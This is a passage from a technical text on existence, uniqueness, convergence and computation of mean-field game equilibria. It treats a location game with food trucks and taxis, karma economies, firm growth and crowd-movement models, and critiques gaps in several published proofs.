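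‖V − V′‖ ≤ γp‖F‖/(1 − γ)².

The table takes ‖F‖ = 1, p = 0.001 and an agent density of β = 1.

| γ | V̄ = 1/(1 − γ) | Bound on the change in V | e^(−β/(1 − γ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.38 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 39.8 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

Multiplying payoffs by 1 − γ, to measure them per decision, removes only one of the two factors. At γ = 0.995, the value in the Manhattan study, the bound on the change is still a fifth of the largest possible payoff.

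The last column is a factor in the lower bound that Yang and colleagues use for the payoff on arrival, and comes from the probability that the bounding queue is empty. As γ approaches 1, this lower bound tends to zero, so the cutoff K_max, which depends on it, grows without limit and the separation rate s has no common bound. At γ = 1, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, and an agent who keeps earning has an infinite expected payoff.

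The theorem still holds for a fixed γ, since continuity needs only finite constants. But letting γ tend to 1 is not enough to obtain an equilibrium for immortal agents, because no single compact set contains the equilibria for all these γ.

### Smoothing the problem and passing to the limit

In some games payoffs are continuous but the correspondence does not have convex values. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping*, study a discrete-time game with one major player and a continuum of minor players, each of whom chooses when to stop. The major player's choices affect everyone, so the aggregate has to specify how the minor players behave after each possible history of the major player's state. The natural correspondence maps an aggregate to the set of the minor players' best responses to all of the major player's optimal strategies. The best responses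 to any one strategy form a convex set, but the union of these sets over all the optimal strategies may not be convex.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a game that lasts from time 0 to time 2. The major player earns 1 by stopping at time 1 or time 2 and nothing by stopping at time 0, so it is optimal to stop at time 1 with any probability p and otherwise at time 2. A minor player earns ½ by stopping at time 0 and ⅓ by stopping at time 2. A minor player who stops at time 1 earns 1 if the major player also stops then and nothing otherwise.

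All minor players stop at time 0 if p = 0 and at time 1 if p = 1. The definition allows any behaviour after histories that have probability zero, so the correspondence's value includes both "everyone stops at 0" and "everyone stops at 1", whatever the major player does. The average of these two has half the minor players stopping at 0 and half at 1 after every history.

Yu and colleagues exclude this average by finding the best stopping time for each history separately, as if minor players knew at time 0 what the major player would do. The average also fails if minor players find out only at time 1. Waiting is then worth p + (1 − p)/3, which equals ½ only when p = ¼, so minor players could split at time 0 only for this p. But when p = ¼, the major player often continues past time 1, and a minor player who sees this should wait for a payoff of ⅓ instead of stopping for a payoff of 0. The average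 is therefore not a best response for any p, and the Fan-Glicksberg theorem does not apply.

Choosing one optimal strategy for the major player would restore convexity, but the choice would have to vary continuously. Michael's selection theorem guarantees a continuous choice from a lower hemicontinuous correspondence with closed convex values, but the best-response correspondence is not lower hemicontinuous where strategies tie for optimal.

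Yu and colleagues instead add a small reward for randomising. The *entropy* of a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero for a certain choice and largest, at ln 2, for an even one. If the major player also receives ε times the entropy of each choice, for some ε > 0, it has exactly one optimal strategy. When the two actions are otherwise worth g₁ and g₀, the probability of the first is

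1 / (1 + e^((g₀ − g₁)/ε)).

This probability is continuous in the payoffs. The union now contains only one set, which is convex, and the Fan-Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium of the smoothed game for each ε.

The last step is to let ε tend to zero. By compactness, some sequence of smoothed equilibria converges. The entropy reward is at most ε ln 2 per period, so it vanishes in the limit. If g₁ < g₀ in the limit, the exponent in the formula tends to infinity and the probability of the first action tends to zero. The major player's limiting strategy therefore uses only optimal actions. The minor players' best-response condition and the consistency condition both have closed graphs, so the limit satisfies them too and is an equilibrium of the original game. For a game without a major player, *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) likewise proves that the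 smoothed best response is unique and continuous, and that subsequences converge to best responses of the original problem as the entropy term vanishes.

It matters whether we find the fixed point before or after letting ε tend to zero. In the example of drivers choosing between neighbourhoods A and B, when a share x of a large population is in A, a driver earns 6.67/x dollars an hour in A and 3.33/(1 − x) in B. The smoothed response has a fixed point at x = 0.652 for ε = 1, 0.665 for ε = 0.1 and 0.6665 for ε = 0.01, and these approach the equilibrium ⅔. If we let ε tend to zero in the response first, the limiting rule sends everyone to the better neighbourhood and splits drivers evenly at a tie. This rule returns 1 for x < ⅔, ½ at x = ⅔ and 0 for x > ⅔, so it has no fixed point.

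If the major player chooses from a continuous set of actions, entropy is harder to control, because it tends to minus infinity as the choice concentrates on a single action. Yu and colleagues show that its absolute value grows no faster than a multiple of |ln ε|, so ε times the entropy still tends to zero. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz-continuous in the action, and that every point of the action set is the tip of a cone of fixed size inside the set. The cone condition ensures that the nearly optimal actions have positive volume.

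## Finding a compact set that the correspondence maps into itself

The correspondence R has convex values and a closed graph, but we still need a nonempty compact convex set of pairs (ξ,V_sw) that R maps into itself. The switching payoff is easy to handle because we can restrict it to a bounded interval. Strategies are harder because they are infinite lists of probabilities.

### Why the set of all strategies is not compact

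Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two strategies by the supremum norm, the largest difference between their probabilities in any state. Let ξ_k be the rule to stay in groups of up to k agents and leave larger ones. Any two of these rules differ by 1 in some state. For example, ξ_3 and ξ_5 differ by 1 when four agents are present. The sequence ξ_1, ξ_2, ξ_3, … therefore has no convergent subsequence, so the set of all strategies is not compact.

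If agents always leave crowds of at least K_max, only finitely many probabilities remain free, and the set of strategies is compact. Agents gain little by staying in a large crowd, because payoffs approach zero as crowds grow. But they leave only if moving is worth more, so the proof needs a positive lower bound on V_sw, the value of moving. Without this bound, agents might stay in arbitrarily large crowds despite the tiny payoffs.

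### A lower bound on the switching payoff

In Appendix E of the preprint, Yang and colleagues work out the least that an arriving agent can expect, whatever strategy the others use. Let π_res(z) be the long-run share of time that the resource spends at level z, and let Ψ be the largest total rate at which it leaves any one level, divided by λ. The bound combines three estimates:

- An agent in a group of n collects F(z,n) if its own clock rings before anything else happens. The probability of this is at least 1/(n(1 + β + Ψ)).
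- By comparison with the fuller queue, the location is at level z and empty with probability at least π_res(z)e^(−β/(1−γ)).
- The balance equations imply that π(z,n) is at least β(1 − γ)/((1 + β + Ψ)n) times π(z,n−1).

Multiplying these and summing over the states that an arriving agent may find gives

V̲ = e^(−β/(1−γ)) Σ π_res(z) F(z,n+1) βⁿ(1 − γ)ⁿ / [(1 + β + Ψ)^(n+1) (n+1)!].

This is positive because F is positive in at least one state. In the food-truck game Ψ = 0, and the formula gives e^(−2)(½ + 0.72/16), or about 0.074. The equilibrium value of 1.435 is about nineteen times as large, but any positive bound is enough.

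### The crowd size K_max

In Appendix F, Yang and colleagues bound what an agent who stays in a crowd of n can earn under any plan. Each of the agent's n − 1 companions leaves at a rate of at most λ, so after a time of ln(n − 1)/(2λ) each is still there with probability at least 1/√(n − 1). On average, at least √(n − 1) companions then remain. Let ℓ be √(ln(n − 1)) rounded down.

- Let K_0 be the crowd size from which F stays below (1 − γ)²V̲/2. If n is at least 4K_0² + 1 and at least half of those √(n − 1) companions remain, the agent's payoff is below this level.
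- Fewer than half of them remain with probability at most e^(−√(n−1)/8).
- The agent's first ℓ decisions take longer than the allotted time with probability at most 2/√ln(n − 1).
- Payoffs after the first ℓ decisions have a weight of at most γ^ℓ.

For large n, all these payoffs together are worth at most ¾(1 − γ)V̲. The agent can also switch later, but only after surviving another decision, so this option adds at most γV_sw. Since V_sw ≥ V̲,

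V_st(z,n) ≤ ¾(1 − γ)V̲ + γV_sw < V_sw,

and leaving is strictly better.

The published cutoff K_max is the larger of 4K_0² + 1 and K_1, where K_1 is the smallest n that satisfies

e^(−√(n−1)/8) + 2/√ln(n − 1) + (1 − γ)γ^ℓ < (1 − γ)²V̲/(4‖F‖).

The factor 1 − γ in the last term on the left is a slip, because the discounted payoffs after decision ℓ can add up to γ^ℓ‖F‖/(1 − γ). Removing the factor may raise K_1, but K_1 remains finite and the proof still works.

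The set consists of all strategies that leave every crowd of at least K_max, combined with all switching payoffs from V̲ to V̄. It is convex and compact, and R maps it into itself. It is also finite-dimensional, so Kakutani's theorem is enough. Yang and colleagues cite the Fan-Glicksberg theorem in the main proof, but their appendix refers to Kakutani's.

### How large K_max is for the food trucks

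In the food-truck game, F is zero for three or more agents, so K_0 = 3 and 4K_0² + 1 = 37. The right-hand side of the condition for K_1 is 0.00461. The term 2/√ln(n − 1) falls below this only when √ln(n − 1) exceeds 433.85, so n must be at least about e^188,228, a number with more than 81,000 digits, even though agents in equilibrium never stay in a group of more than two.

Most of the excess comes from the bound on the time of the ℓ-th decision, and a direct calculation avoids it. The agent's clock rings at rate λ, and the agent survives all its rings up to time t with probability e^(−λ(1−γ)t). In the food-truck game it therefore makes decisions at an expected rate of e^(−t/2). It earns something only if at most one of its n − 1 original companions remains, and each remains with probability at least e^(−t). Integrating over t shows that the expected number of paying decisions is at most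 about 2.66/√n. Since no payoff exceeds 1,

V_st(n) ≤ 2.66/√n + ½V_sw, approximately.

With the lower bound of 0.074 for V_sw, leaving is better in every crowd larger than about 5,200. Using the equilibrium value of 1.435 in the same inequality lowers this cutoff to about 14.

For other survival probabilities, the first term shrinks like n^(−(1−γ)). In the Manhattan study, 1 − γ is 0.005, so halving this term requires multiplying n by 2^200, and V̲ contains the factor e^(−80,000). The improved cutoff therefore also does not realistically describe taxi drivers, but the existence proof only requires it to be finite.

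### Convergence state by state

We can avoid the cutoff by changing the topology. If convergence means convergence state by state, the rules ξ_k converge to the rule of always staying, because in any given state ξ_k prescribes staying for all large enough k. The set of all strategies is a product of intervals [0,1], one for each state, so it is compact in this topology by Tychonoff's theorem. It is also convex and lies in a locally convex Hausdorff space.

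Let K be the set of all pairs of a strategy and a switching payoff from 0 to V̄. R maps K into itself, because V_arr lies between 0 and V̄ whenever V_sw does. It remains to prove that R has a closed graph in the new topology. The following proof is not from a published source.

The earlier proof that the invariant distribution is continuous still applies, because it requires only that strategies converge state by state. Mean occupancy and κ(ξ) are then continuous by the same arguments as before.

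We approximate the continuation payoffs by applying the Bellman operator T repeatedly, starting from U_0 = 0, so that U_(j+1) = TU_j. After j steps the error is at most γ^j V̄ in every state, for every ξ and every V_sw in the interval. Since a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, it is enough to show that U_j(z,n) is continuous in ξ and V_sw for each j and each state (z,n).

This follows by induction on j. The only difficult part of TU_j is the expected value of U_j when the agent's clock next rings. Before that ring, more than m others arrive with probability

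(κ/(κ + λ))^(m+1) ≤ (β/(1 + β))^(m+1),

because κ is at most βλ. Apart from this small probability, the location stays in states with at most n + m agents. Only finitely many transition rates matter there, and the expectation solves a finite linear system whose solution varies continuously with them. Letting m grow gives another uniform limit, so U_(j+1)(z,n) is continuous.

In the food-truck game, eight steps bring the error below 0.008, and allowing at most 12 arrivals between decisions adds less than 0.001. Therefore, with κ and V_sw fixed, if two strategies agree in all groups of up to n + 96 agents, their values V(n) differ by less than 0.01.

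The convergence of V_st need not be uniform over all n. The payoff on arrival V_arr is still continuous, because V_st is bounded and one finite set of states contains almost all the probability of every π. The closed-graph argument for best responses also still works, since we compare V_st with V_sw in one state at a time. The Fan-Glicksberg theorem now gives a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem would not be enough, because K is infinite-dimensional.

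### Whether payoffs must vanish in a crowd

The second proof requires F to be bounded, which makes V̄ finite, and uses mortality to limit the size of crowds. It does not assume that F tends to zero, so the location game has an equilibrium for every bounded nonnegative F.

For example, let F(n) = n/(n + 1), so members of an online community always prefer a larger one. An agent in a huge community who never leaves expects almost 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value. A new arrival expects less because it may land in a small community. In equilibrium, agents therefore stay in all sufficiently large communities, the opposite of Theorem 3.1's conclusion about crowds. The communities remain finite because members die and newcomers arrive at random.

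If F does tend to zero, we can recover the last part of Theorem 3.1 after finding the equilibrium. The bounds V̲ and K_max hold for every strategy of the other agents, so they hold for the equilibrium strategy.

F does not even have to be bounded. Suppose F(n) = n. If an agent starts in a group of n, its expected group size at any later decision is at most n + β/(1 − γ). Its discounted payoff is therefore finite, and we can again confine V_sw to a bounded interval. But V_st now grows with n, so tightness alone no longer makes V_arr continuous, and the proof also needs uniform integrability. The Poisson bound gives both properties, but some other games have only tightness.

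### Karma economies

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) studies a currency that people can earn only by giving way to others. Two agents drawn at random from a large population compete for a resource, such as the next free driver or the right to cross an intersection first. Each bids a whole number of karma points, up to the number it holds. The higher bidder wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Under the rule "pay bid to peer", the winner pays its bid to the loser. Under "pay bid to society", the payments go into a pool that is shared among everyone.

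An agent's state consists of its karma k and its current urgency, which is the penalty for losing. Urgency takes finitely many values. An agent discounts later rewards by a factor α, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Elokda and colleagues use the correspondence SE, which combines one-step best responses with next period's distribution. Each k allows finitely many bids, so the set of strategies is again a product of compact sets. The population distribution d is harder to keep in a compact set because karma has no upper limit.

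Payments and redistribution leave the average holding k̄ unchanged, so Elokda and colleagues work with the set of distributions whose mean is exactly k̄. They measure distance in ℓ¹, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A subset of ℓ¹ is compact if it is bounded, closed and tight. The set is tight because at most a share k̄/k of agents can hold k points or more. With a mean of 10, for instance, at most one agent in a hundred can hold 1,000 or more.

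Their proof also calls the set closed, which is false when k̄ > 0. Let δ_n be the distribution in which everyone holds n points, and consider

d_n = (1 − k̄/n)δ_0 + (k̄/n)δ_n.

With k̄ = 1, the distributions d_n have the same form as those in the earlier example of nearly empty locations, where mean occupancy could jump. Each d_n has mean k̄ but is only 2k̄/n away from δ_0, which has mean 0. If k̄ = 10 and n is a million, one agent in 100,000 holds a million points and the rest hold none. The distributions with mean k̄ are tight but not uniformly integrable, so they do not form a compact set.

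The sequence exposes a gap in the proof but does not by itself refute the theorem, because an equilibrium might lie in some smaller compact set. A version of the text that cites the published journal article still contains the compactness claim. *To Travel Quickly or to Park Conveniently* (2024) extends the model to several resources, with exchange rates between their separate karma accounts, and states that an equilibrium is also guaranteed in the extended model. If that guarantee uses the same compactness claim, it has the same gap.

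### A case with no equilibrium

One case allowed by the theorem has no equilibrium with positive mean karma. Let α = 0, so that agents care only about the present, let every urgency be positive, and let winners pay their bids to the losers. Elokda and colleagues observe that agents then bid everything they have. Suppose that a share p of agents holds some karma. If two of them meet, the winner hands over its whole holding, and only the loser still has any. If one of them meets an agent with nothing, the karma changes hands. Each match in which anyone has karma thus leaves exactly one holder, so the share of holders in the next round is

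½(1 − (1 − p)²) = p − p²/2.

This equals p only if p = 0. No distribution with positive mean is stationary, so the theorem as stated fails in this case.

According to Elokda and colleagues, all the karma in a finite population ends up with one agent at a time. With 200 agents and an average of 10 points, that agent holds 2,000. The distribution is then d_n with n = 2,000, and it approaches δ_0 as the population grows.

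For α > 0 the argument does not apply, because an agent may gain by saving some karma for a more urgent occasion. Elokda and colleagues compute equilibria under this payment rule for α ≥ 0.15 and find lower positive values numerically difficult. These computations suggest that patient agents keep karma in circulation, but they do not prove it, because a computer has to cut off holdings at some finite level.

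### Possible repairs

The simplest change is to allow every distribution whose mean is at most k̄. This set is closed, because mean karma can fall in the limit but cannot rise, so it is compact. But it also contains δ_0, the distribution in which nobody has karma. Everyone then bids zero and a coin toss decides every contest, which is an equilibrium for every α. The fixed point that the theorem guarantees might be this equilibrium.

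A cap on holdings keeps the mean fixed. Suppose that no agent may hold more than M points, and that a winner pays only as much of its bid as the loser has room for. Then there are finitely many states, the distributions with mean k̄ form a compact set, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium for every M ≥ k̄. This proves existence for a mechanism with a cap, but as M grows, these equilibria need not converge to an equilibrium of the mechanism without one. When α = 0, the only stationary distribution for each M has a share k̄/M of agents at the cap and everyone else at zero. These are the distributions d_n with n = M, and they converge to δ_0.

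One could also bound the second moment, the average of k². If it is at most C, holdings above k contribute at most C/k to the mean, so uniform integrability holds and the mean cannot drop in the limit. The distributions with mean k̄ and second moment at most C form a compact convex set, but under "pay bid to peer" the correspondence may not map this set into itself. If all agents bid everything, holdings k and k′ become 0 and k + k′, and the second moment rises by k̄² in every round.

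A tax can offset this rise. Suppose that all agents are matched at the same time. After each round, the system takes a share t of everyone's karma and returns tk̄ to each agent, rounding at random so that expected holdings stay the same. No bidding strategy can raise the second moment by more than k̄² before the tax. If the second moment was S, it is therefore at most

(1 − t)²S + k̄² + ¼

after the tax, where ¼ allows for the rounding. With k̄ = 10 and t = 0.05, a second moment of at most 1,029 stays at most 1,029. The correspondence then maps a compact convex set into itself, and an equilibrium with mean 10 exists.

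Elokda and colleagues simulate a different tax, 0.005k², to reduce patient agents' advantage over impatient ones under "pay bid to society". In the existence proof, a tax would also serve to prevent karma from concentrating in a vanishing share of the population. As with the cap, the proof would then establish existence for a modified mechanism.

### Firms that could grow without limit

Adlakha and colleagues deal with escaping mass by choosing a stronger topology and restricting the incentives to grow. For a state x that is a nonnegative whole number, their 1-p norm measures the distance between two population distributions f and g by

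Σ x^p |f(x) − g(x)|.

A small difference in probability at a very large state can therefore put two distributions far apart. With p = 1, the karma distribution d_n stays at distance k̄ from δ_0 for every n. The mean is a continuous function of the distribution in this topology. Compactness is harder to obtain, but it is enough that a moment of order higher than p has the same bound for every distribution in the set.

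Adlakha and colleagues obtain such bounds from conditions they describe as decreasing returns to higher states. As the state grows, the gain from increasing it further must disappear. At large states, agents then act nearly as if they cared only about the present. Under such actions, a large state must fall on average, whatever the population distribution.

To see why this limits the tail, suppose that a firm's state changes by at most 1 per period and falls by at least ε on average whenever it is x₀ or more. Let Δ be the change in one period. In a stationary distribution with a finite second moment, the average of x² stays constant, so

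E[2xΔ + Δ²] = 0.

States below x₀ contribute at most 2x₀ to the first term, and Δ² is at most 1. Hence states at or above x₀ contribute at most (2x₀ + 1)/(2ε) to the mean. With x₀ = 20 and ε = 0.2, the mean is at most 20 + 41/0.4 = 122.5. The same argument with higher powers of x bounds higher moments.

In their example of firms that invest in product quality, x is the quality level. A firm that invests a succeeds in raising its quality with probability ηa/(1 + ηa), where η measures the effectiveness of investment, and its product loses one level with probability δ. Quality therefore changes on average by

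ηa/(1 + ηa) − δ

per period. The firm's revenue is proportional to (x + 1)^θ, divided by the population average of this quantity. If θ = ½, one more level raises (x + 1)^θ by 0.41 at x = 0 but by only 0.05 at x = 99. Investment has a constant marginal cost, so it stops being worthwhile at high quality, and depreciation then pulls the firm back. Adlakha and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists whenever θ < 1.

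If θ ≥ 1, the gain from another level no longer disappears, and firms may keep investing and grow without limit. The condition θ < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, because an equilibrium can still exist if investment is weak enough. For example, with η = 1, δ = 0.6 and a maximum investment of 1, quality falls by at least 0.1 per period on average at every positive level, however much the firm invests, so the bound on the tail holds for every strategy.

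Two variants show why the bounds must hold for all population distributions at once. In the first, firms also learn from competitors with better products, which adds up to s to a firm's effective investment. A firm that invests nothing might then keep growing because its rivals are large. Adlakha and colleagues exclude this by requiring

s < δ/((1 − δ)η).

With η = 1 and δ = 0.2, the spillover must stay below 0.25. In the second variant, firms gain experience by producing, and they produce for current profit even when they have nothing more to learn. When experience is high, it must therefore fall on average at every output from zero up to the largest that a firm with unlimited experience would choose for current profit alone.

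In the location game, mortality limits crowds under every strategy. In these industries, a bad strategy could make firms grow forever, but optimal strategies do not, which is why the compact set exists. The theorem for karma needs a comparable mechanism that reduces large holdings, and conservation of the mean does not provide one.

### Trajectories with a speed limit

The same problem arises when the unknown is a distribution over entire trajectories. Sadeghi Arjmand and Mazanti (2021), in *Multi-Population Minimal-Time Mean Field Games*, study several crowds, each trying to reach its own target as quickly as possible. An agent's maximum speed depends on its position and on where everyone else is, but always lies between two positive constants, c_min and c_max. An equilibrium assigns each crowd a probability distribution over trajectories. Almost every trajectory must be optimal given the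 congestion that all the trajectories together produce.

Without an upper limit on speed, a set of trajectories need not be compact. For example, if the k-th agent walks one metre at k metres per second and then stops, the paths approach an instantaneous jump as k grows, and a jump is not a continuous path. With the limit c_max, an agent can move at most c_max × h in a time h. By the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem, all such paths that start in a given bounded region form a compact set under uniform convergence on every bounded time interval.

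In Sadeghi Arjmand and Mazanti's model, the crowds may start anywhere in space, so they may not fit in any bounded region. But each crowd's initial distribution is fixed, so a large enough ball contains all but a small share of each crowd. The paths that start in this ball form a compact set, which has almost all the probability under every possible distribution over paths. These distributions are therefore tight, and the set of them is compact by Prohorov's theorem.

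The minimum speed c_min also rules out arbitrarily long delays. Suppose that the k-th agent waits k minutes and then walks to the target. On any bounded time interval, the agents stand still once k is large enough, so the limit path never reaches the target. Such delays are not optimal when c_min is positive, because an agent at distance D from its target can always reach it within time D/c_min.

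## What an existence proof leaves undecided

On a compact convex set, the fixed-point theorem gives at least one mean-field equilibrium of the location game. It does not determine how many equilibria there are, whether play would ever reach one, how well an equilibrium describes a city with finitely many agents, or how to compute one. Answering each of these questions requires further assumptions.

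### Several equilibria in one game

The identity map on K satisfies all the hypotheses of the Fan-Glicksberg theorem, and every point of K is a fixed point, so the theorem cannot give uniqueness. Yang and colleagues expect that the location game may have several equilibria when F has more than one peak, because an agent may then prefer to stay if others stay and to leave if others leave. The following example, which is not from a published source, confirms this.

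Suppose that people move between card tables, with one resource level, λ = 1 and γ = ½. A lone player can play solitaire, so F(1) = 1. Two players have no game, so F(2) = 0. Three have the best game, with F(3) = 1.75, and larger groups get nothing. Let β be so small that new arrivals are negligible and a player who moves almost always finds an empty table. Moving is then worth about 1/(1 − ½) = 2, and players always leave a table of two. A player at a table of three can reconsider at every ring, so they need only compare the expected next payoff from staying with the payoff of 1 from moving.

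- If the other two leave when their clocks ring, the player has two, one or no companions at the next ring with probability ⅓ each. The expected payoff is (1.75 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.92, so leaving is better.
- If the other two choose to stay, each departs only by dying, at rate ½. Both are still there at the player's next ring with probability ½. Otherwise the survivor leaves at its own first ring, so the player has one companion with probability ¼ and none with probability ¼. The expected payoff is ½ × 1.75 + ¼ = 1.125, so staying is better.

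Both comparisons are strict, so they still hold for small positive β. We can apply the existence proof twice, once to the strategies that leave tables of three and once to the strategies that stay at them. In both cases we restrict attention to strategies that leave tables of two and to switching payoffs close to 2. Both sets are compact and convex, and R maps each into itself, so each contains an equilibrium.

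Uniqueness needs an argument that excludes a second equilibrium. Light and Weintraub (2019), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, give one for games such as competition in capacity, where a firm's state is its capacity and the price depends on total output. They assume that

- each population distribution has only one optimal strategy;
- with the population held fixed, an agent's state has the same long-run distribution from every starting point;
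- a higher state today makes higher states more likely tomorrow;
- a higher population makes higher states less likely tomorrow;
- any two population distributions can be ranked, in a way that agrees with first-order stochastic dominance, and two with the same rank give the same payoffs and transitions.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are both equilibrium distributions and s₂ ranks at least as high as s₁. One firm in each population starts from the same capacity. The firm that faces s₂ is less likely to move up, and once it is behind, its lower capacity keeps it behind. Its capacity distribution therefore stays below the other firm's in every period. Its distribution converges to s₂ and the other firm's converges to s₁, so s₁ dominates s₂ and ranks at least as high. The two ranks are therefore equal, so both populations lead to the same strategy and the same Markov chain. That chain has only one long-run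 distribution, so s₁ = s₂.

In the capacity example, total output ranks the populations. If payoffs depend on one aggregate and transitions on another, some populations may not be comparable, and the argument proves only that no equilibrium ranks strictly above another.

This theorem does not cover the location game, where the food trucks' equilibrium depends on a tie between two optimal actions. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the equilibrium is unique when payoffs never rise with crowding and the resource has two levels. They support the conjecture with numerical experiments but have no proof.

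### Reaching an equilibrium

Agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even if it is unique. Elokda and colleagues cite games with a periodic transition matrix, like the earlier example in which all agents swap between two states every period. If 70 per cent of agents start in the first state, its share alternates between 70 and 30 per cent forever.

The cycle depends on everyone moving at the same time. If each agent moves when its own clock rings, at rate δ, the share d in the first state changes at rate δ(1 − 2d) and converges to ½. The location game uses such clocks, and for any fixed strategy and arrival rate, the distribution of a location's state converges to π.

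The strategy may keep changing, however, as it does when food trucks repeatedly adopt the best response to the current pure rule. Elokda and colleagues give equations in which the strategy and the distribution adjust together. For a broad class of adjustment rules, they prove that the rest points are exactly the stationary equilibria. They leave open whether the strategy and distribution converge to those points.

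Cycles can also arise because transition probabilities depend on the aggregates. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) gives an example in which agents have only one action and move to state 1 with probability equal to the share of agents in state 2. If a share α starts in state 1, the share in that state then alternates between 1 − α and α. The equilibrium is α = ½, and no other starting point leads to it.

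Moving only part of the way at each step cures this example but not all others. Light lets the probability of moving to state 2 be

(1 + c)/2 − c × (share in state 2),

clipped to [0,1]. The equilibrium is again ½. If the population moves a fraction a of the way towards its new distribution each period, a small distance from ½ is multiplied by 1 − a(1 + c). With a = 0.1, the distance grows whenever c exceeds 19.

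A contraction would guarantee both convergence and uniqueness, by Banach's theorem. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, note that such guarantees usually require heavy smoothing, which biases the result. The bias can be large, as it is for the drivers choosing between neighbourhoods A and B. When we add an entropy reward with weight ε and apply the smoothed response repeatedly, the drivers settle near its fixed point only if ε is above about 9.4. At ε = 10, the fixed point has 58.4 per cent of drivers in A instead of 66.7 per cent. Drivers then earn $11.42 an hour in A and $8.01 in B, so those in B would gain a lot by moving.

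### From the continuum to a finite population

A mean-field equilibrium is useful for a real city if its strategy is nearly optimal with finitely many agents. In the definition by Adlakha and colleagues, all players but one use the equilibrium strategy, and their initial states are drawn independently from the equilibrium distribution f. The remaining player may use any strategy that tracks the states of all the others. The most this player can gain by deviating must tend to zero with probability 1 as the number of players grows.

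They prove this property when actions form a compact set, states change by a bounded amount per period, and payoffs grow no faster than a power of the state. Payoffs and transitions must also be continuous in the 1-p norm, and f must have a finite p-th moment. The proof shows that in each period the actual population approaches f in this norm, and then uses the continuity of payoffs. The moment condition excludes dominant players, whom the others would gain by watching. Adlakha and colleagues' conditions for existence bound the tails of all equilibria, so the approximation needs no separate check.

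Their theorem assumes a fixed set of players. They conjecture that it extends to games with entry and exit, such as the location game. Yang and colleagues leave the approximation open for that game, because a proof would have to show that the correlations between locations vanish as the city grows.

A limit theorem of this kind does not give the population size needed for a good approximation. Yardim and colleagues supply bounds for games with finitely many states and actions, whose rewards and transitions are Lipschitz-continuous in the population distribution. Suppose first that, under any fixed strategy, one period of play never increases the distance between two population distributions. For a discount factor γ, a player in a stationary equilibrium can then gain at most a multiple of

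(1 − γ)^(−3)/√N

by deviating when there are N players. Quadrupling the population halves this bound.

Without that assumption, convergence can be extremely slow. For every γ above 0.71, Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which the possible gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). With γ = 0.95 the exponent is −0.074, so the population must grow nearly 12,000-fold to halve this lower bound.

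The construction relies on an unstable balance. In a version with a finite horizon, half the population should be on the left and half on the right at every even period. With 10,000 players, chance makes the initial split differ from an even one by about half a percentage point. The transitions multiply this error by about five every two periods, so it reaches 12.5 points after four periods. Soon all the players are on the same side, where the mean-field strategy performs badly. To prevent this, the number of players must grow exponentially with the length of the game.

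Even when the approximation is good, a mean-field equilibrium may not be the limit of exact equilibria of finite games. Suppose that posting in a forum gives a payoff equal to the share of members who post, and that not posting gives zero. In a continuum, "nobody posts" is an equilibrium, because a single post leaves the share at zero. With N members, anyone who posts gets at least 1/N, so posting is always strictly better and the only exact equilibrium is that everyone posts, however large N is. "Nobody posts" is still an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, since a member who deviates gains only 1/N, but the exact equilibria don't converge to it as N grows.

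### Searching for thresholds

When payoffs never rise with crowding, the existence of a threshold equilibrium greatly reduces the search. With two resource levels, the unknowns are the thresholds x₀ and x₁ and the switching payoff V_sw. For each trial triple, Yang and colleagues cut off the number of agents at 200, find κ by bisection and approximate the continuation payoffs by repeated substitution. They then compute the distance from the triple to its image under R,

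|V_sw − V_arr| + the distance from (x₀,x₁) to the nearest optimal pair of thresholds.

This distance is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. They minimise it with the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps a few trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one, often with its reflection through the others. The method can stop at a point that is only locally best, so they start it from many points on a grid. They accept a result if its distance is below 10⁻⁸. The search is not guaranteed to succeed, but in all their experiments with two resource levels the final distance was below 10⁻¹⁰.

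Yang and colleagues use approximately optimal thresholds in this calculation. Exact ones would be a poor guide, as the food-truck game shows. The equilibrium threshold is 2.449. At 2.45, leaving a shared location is strictly better than staying, so the only optimal threshold is 2, which is 0.45 away. The exact distance stays large until the search lands precisely on the equilibrium. If we treat two payoffs as tied whenever they differ by at most 0.0001, thresholds between roughly 2.443 and 2.455 all pass as equilibria. This leaves the computed strategy slightly uncertain, but an agent could gain very little by deviating from it.

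With this method, Yang and colleagues study a resource that switches between 0 and 1 at equal rates. If it switches slowly, agents tolerate much more crowding at a rich location than at a poor one. If it switches quickly, the two thresholds are close together, because the present level is a poor guide to future payoffs. The effect on welfare depends on how agents share the resource:

- With F = z/√n, the total payoff at a rich location rises with the number of agents. Faster switching spreads agents over poor locations too and lowers welfare.
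- With F = z/n^1.5, the total falls with the number of agents, and the same spreading raises welfare.

A static model would miss both effects, since half the locations are rich at any moment whatever the speed.

### The commission experiment

Yang and colleagues apply the same method to Manhattan, starting from a commission of 15 per cent at both levels of demand. They report the following changes in revenue.

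| Commission, normal demand | Commission, high demand | Drivers | Platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 17.5% | −2.94% | +16.66% | 0.00% |
| 15% | 20% | −2.36% | +13.20% | −0.02% |
| 20% | 15% | −3.49% | +19.46% | −0.04% |
| 20% | 20% | −5.88% | +33.32% | 0.00% |

Each row compares two computed equilibria, and nobody has proved that either is unique. If there were several equilibria, the result could depend on which ones the search found.

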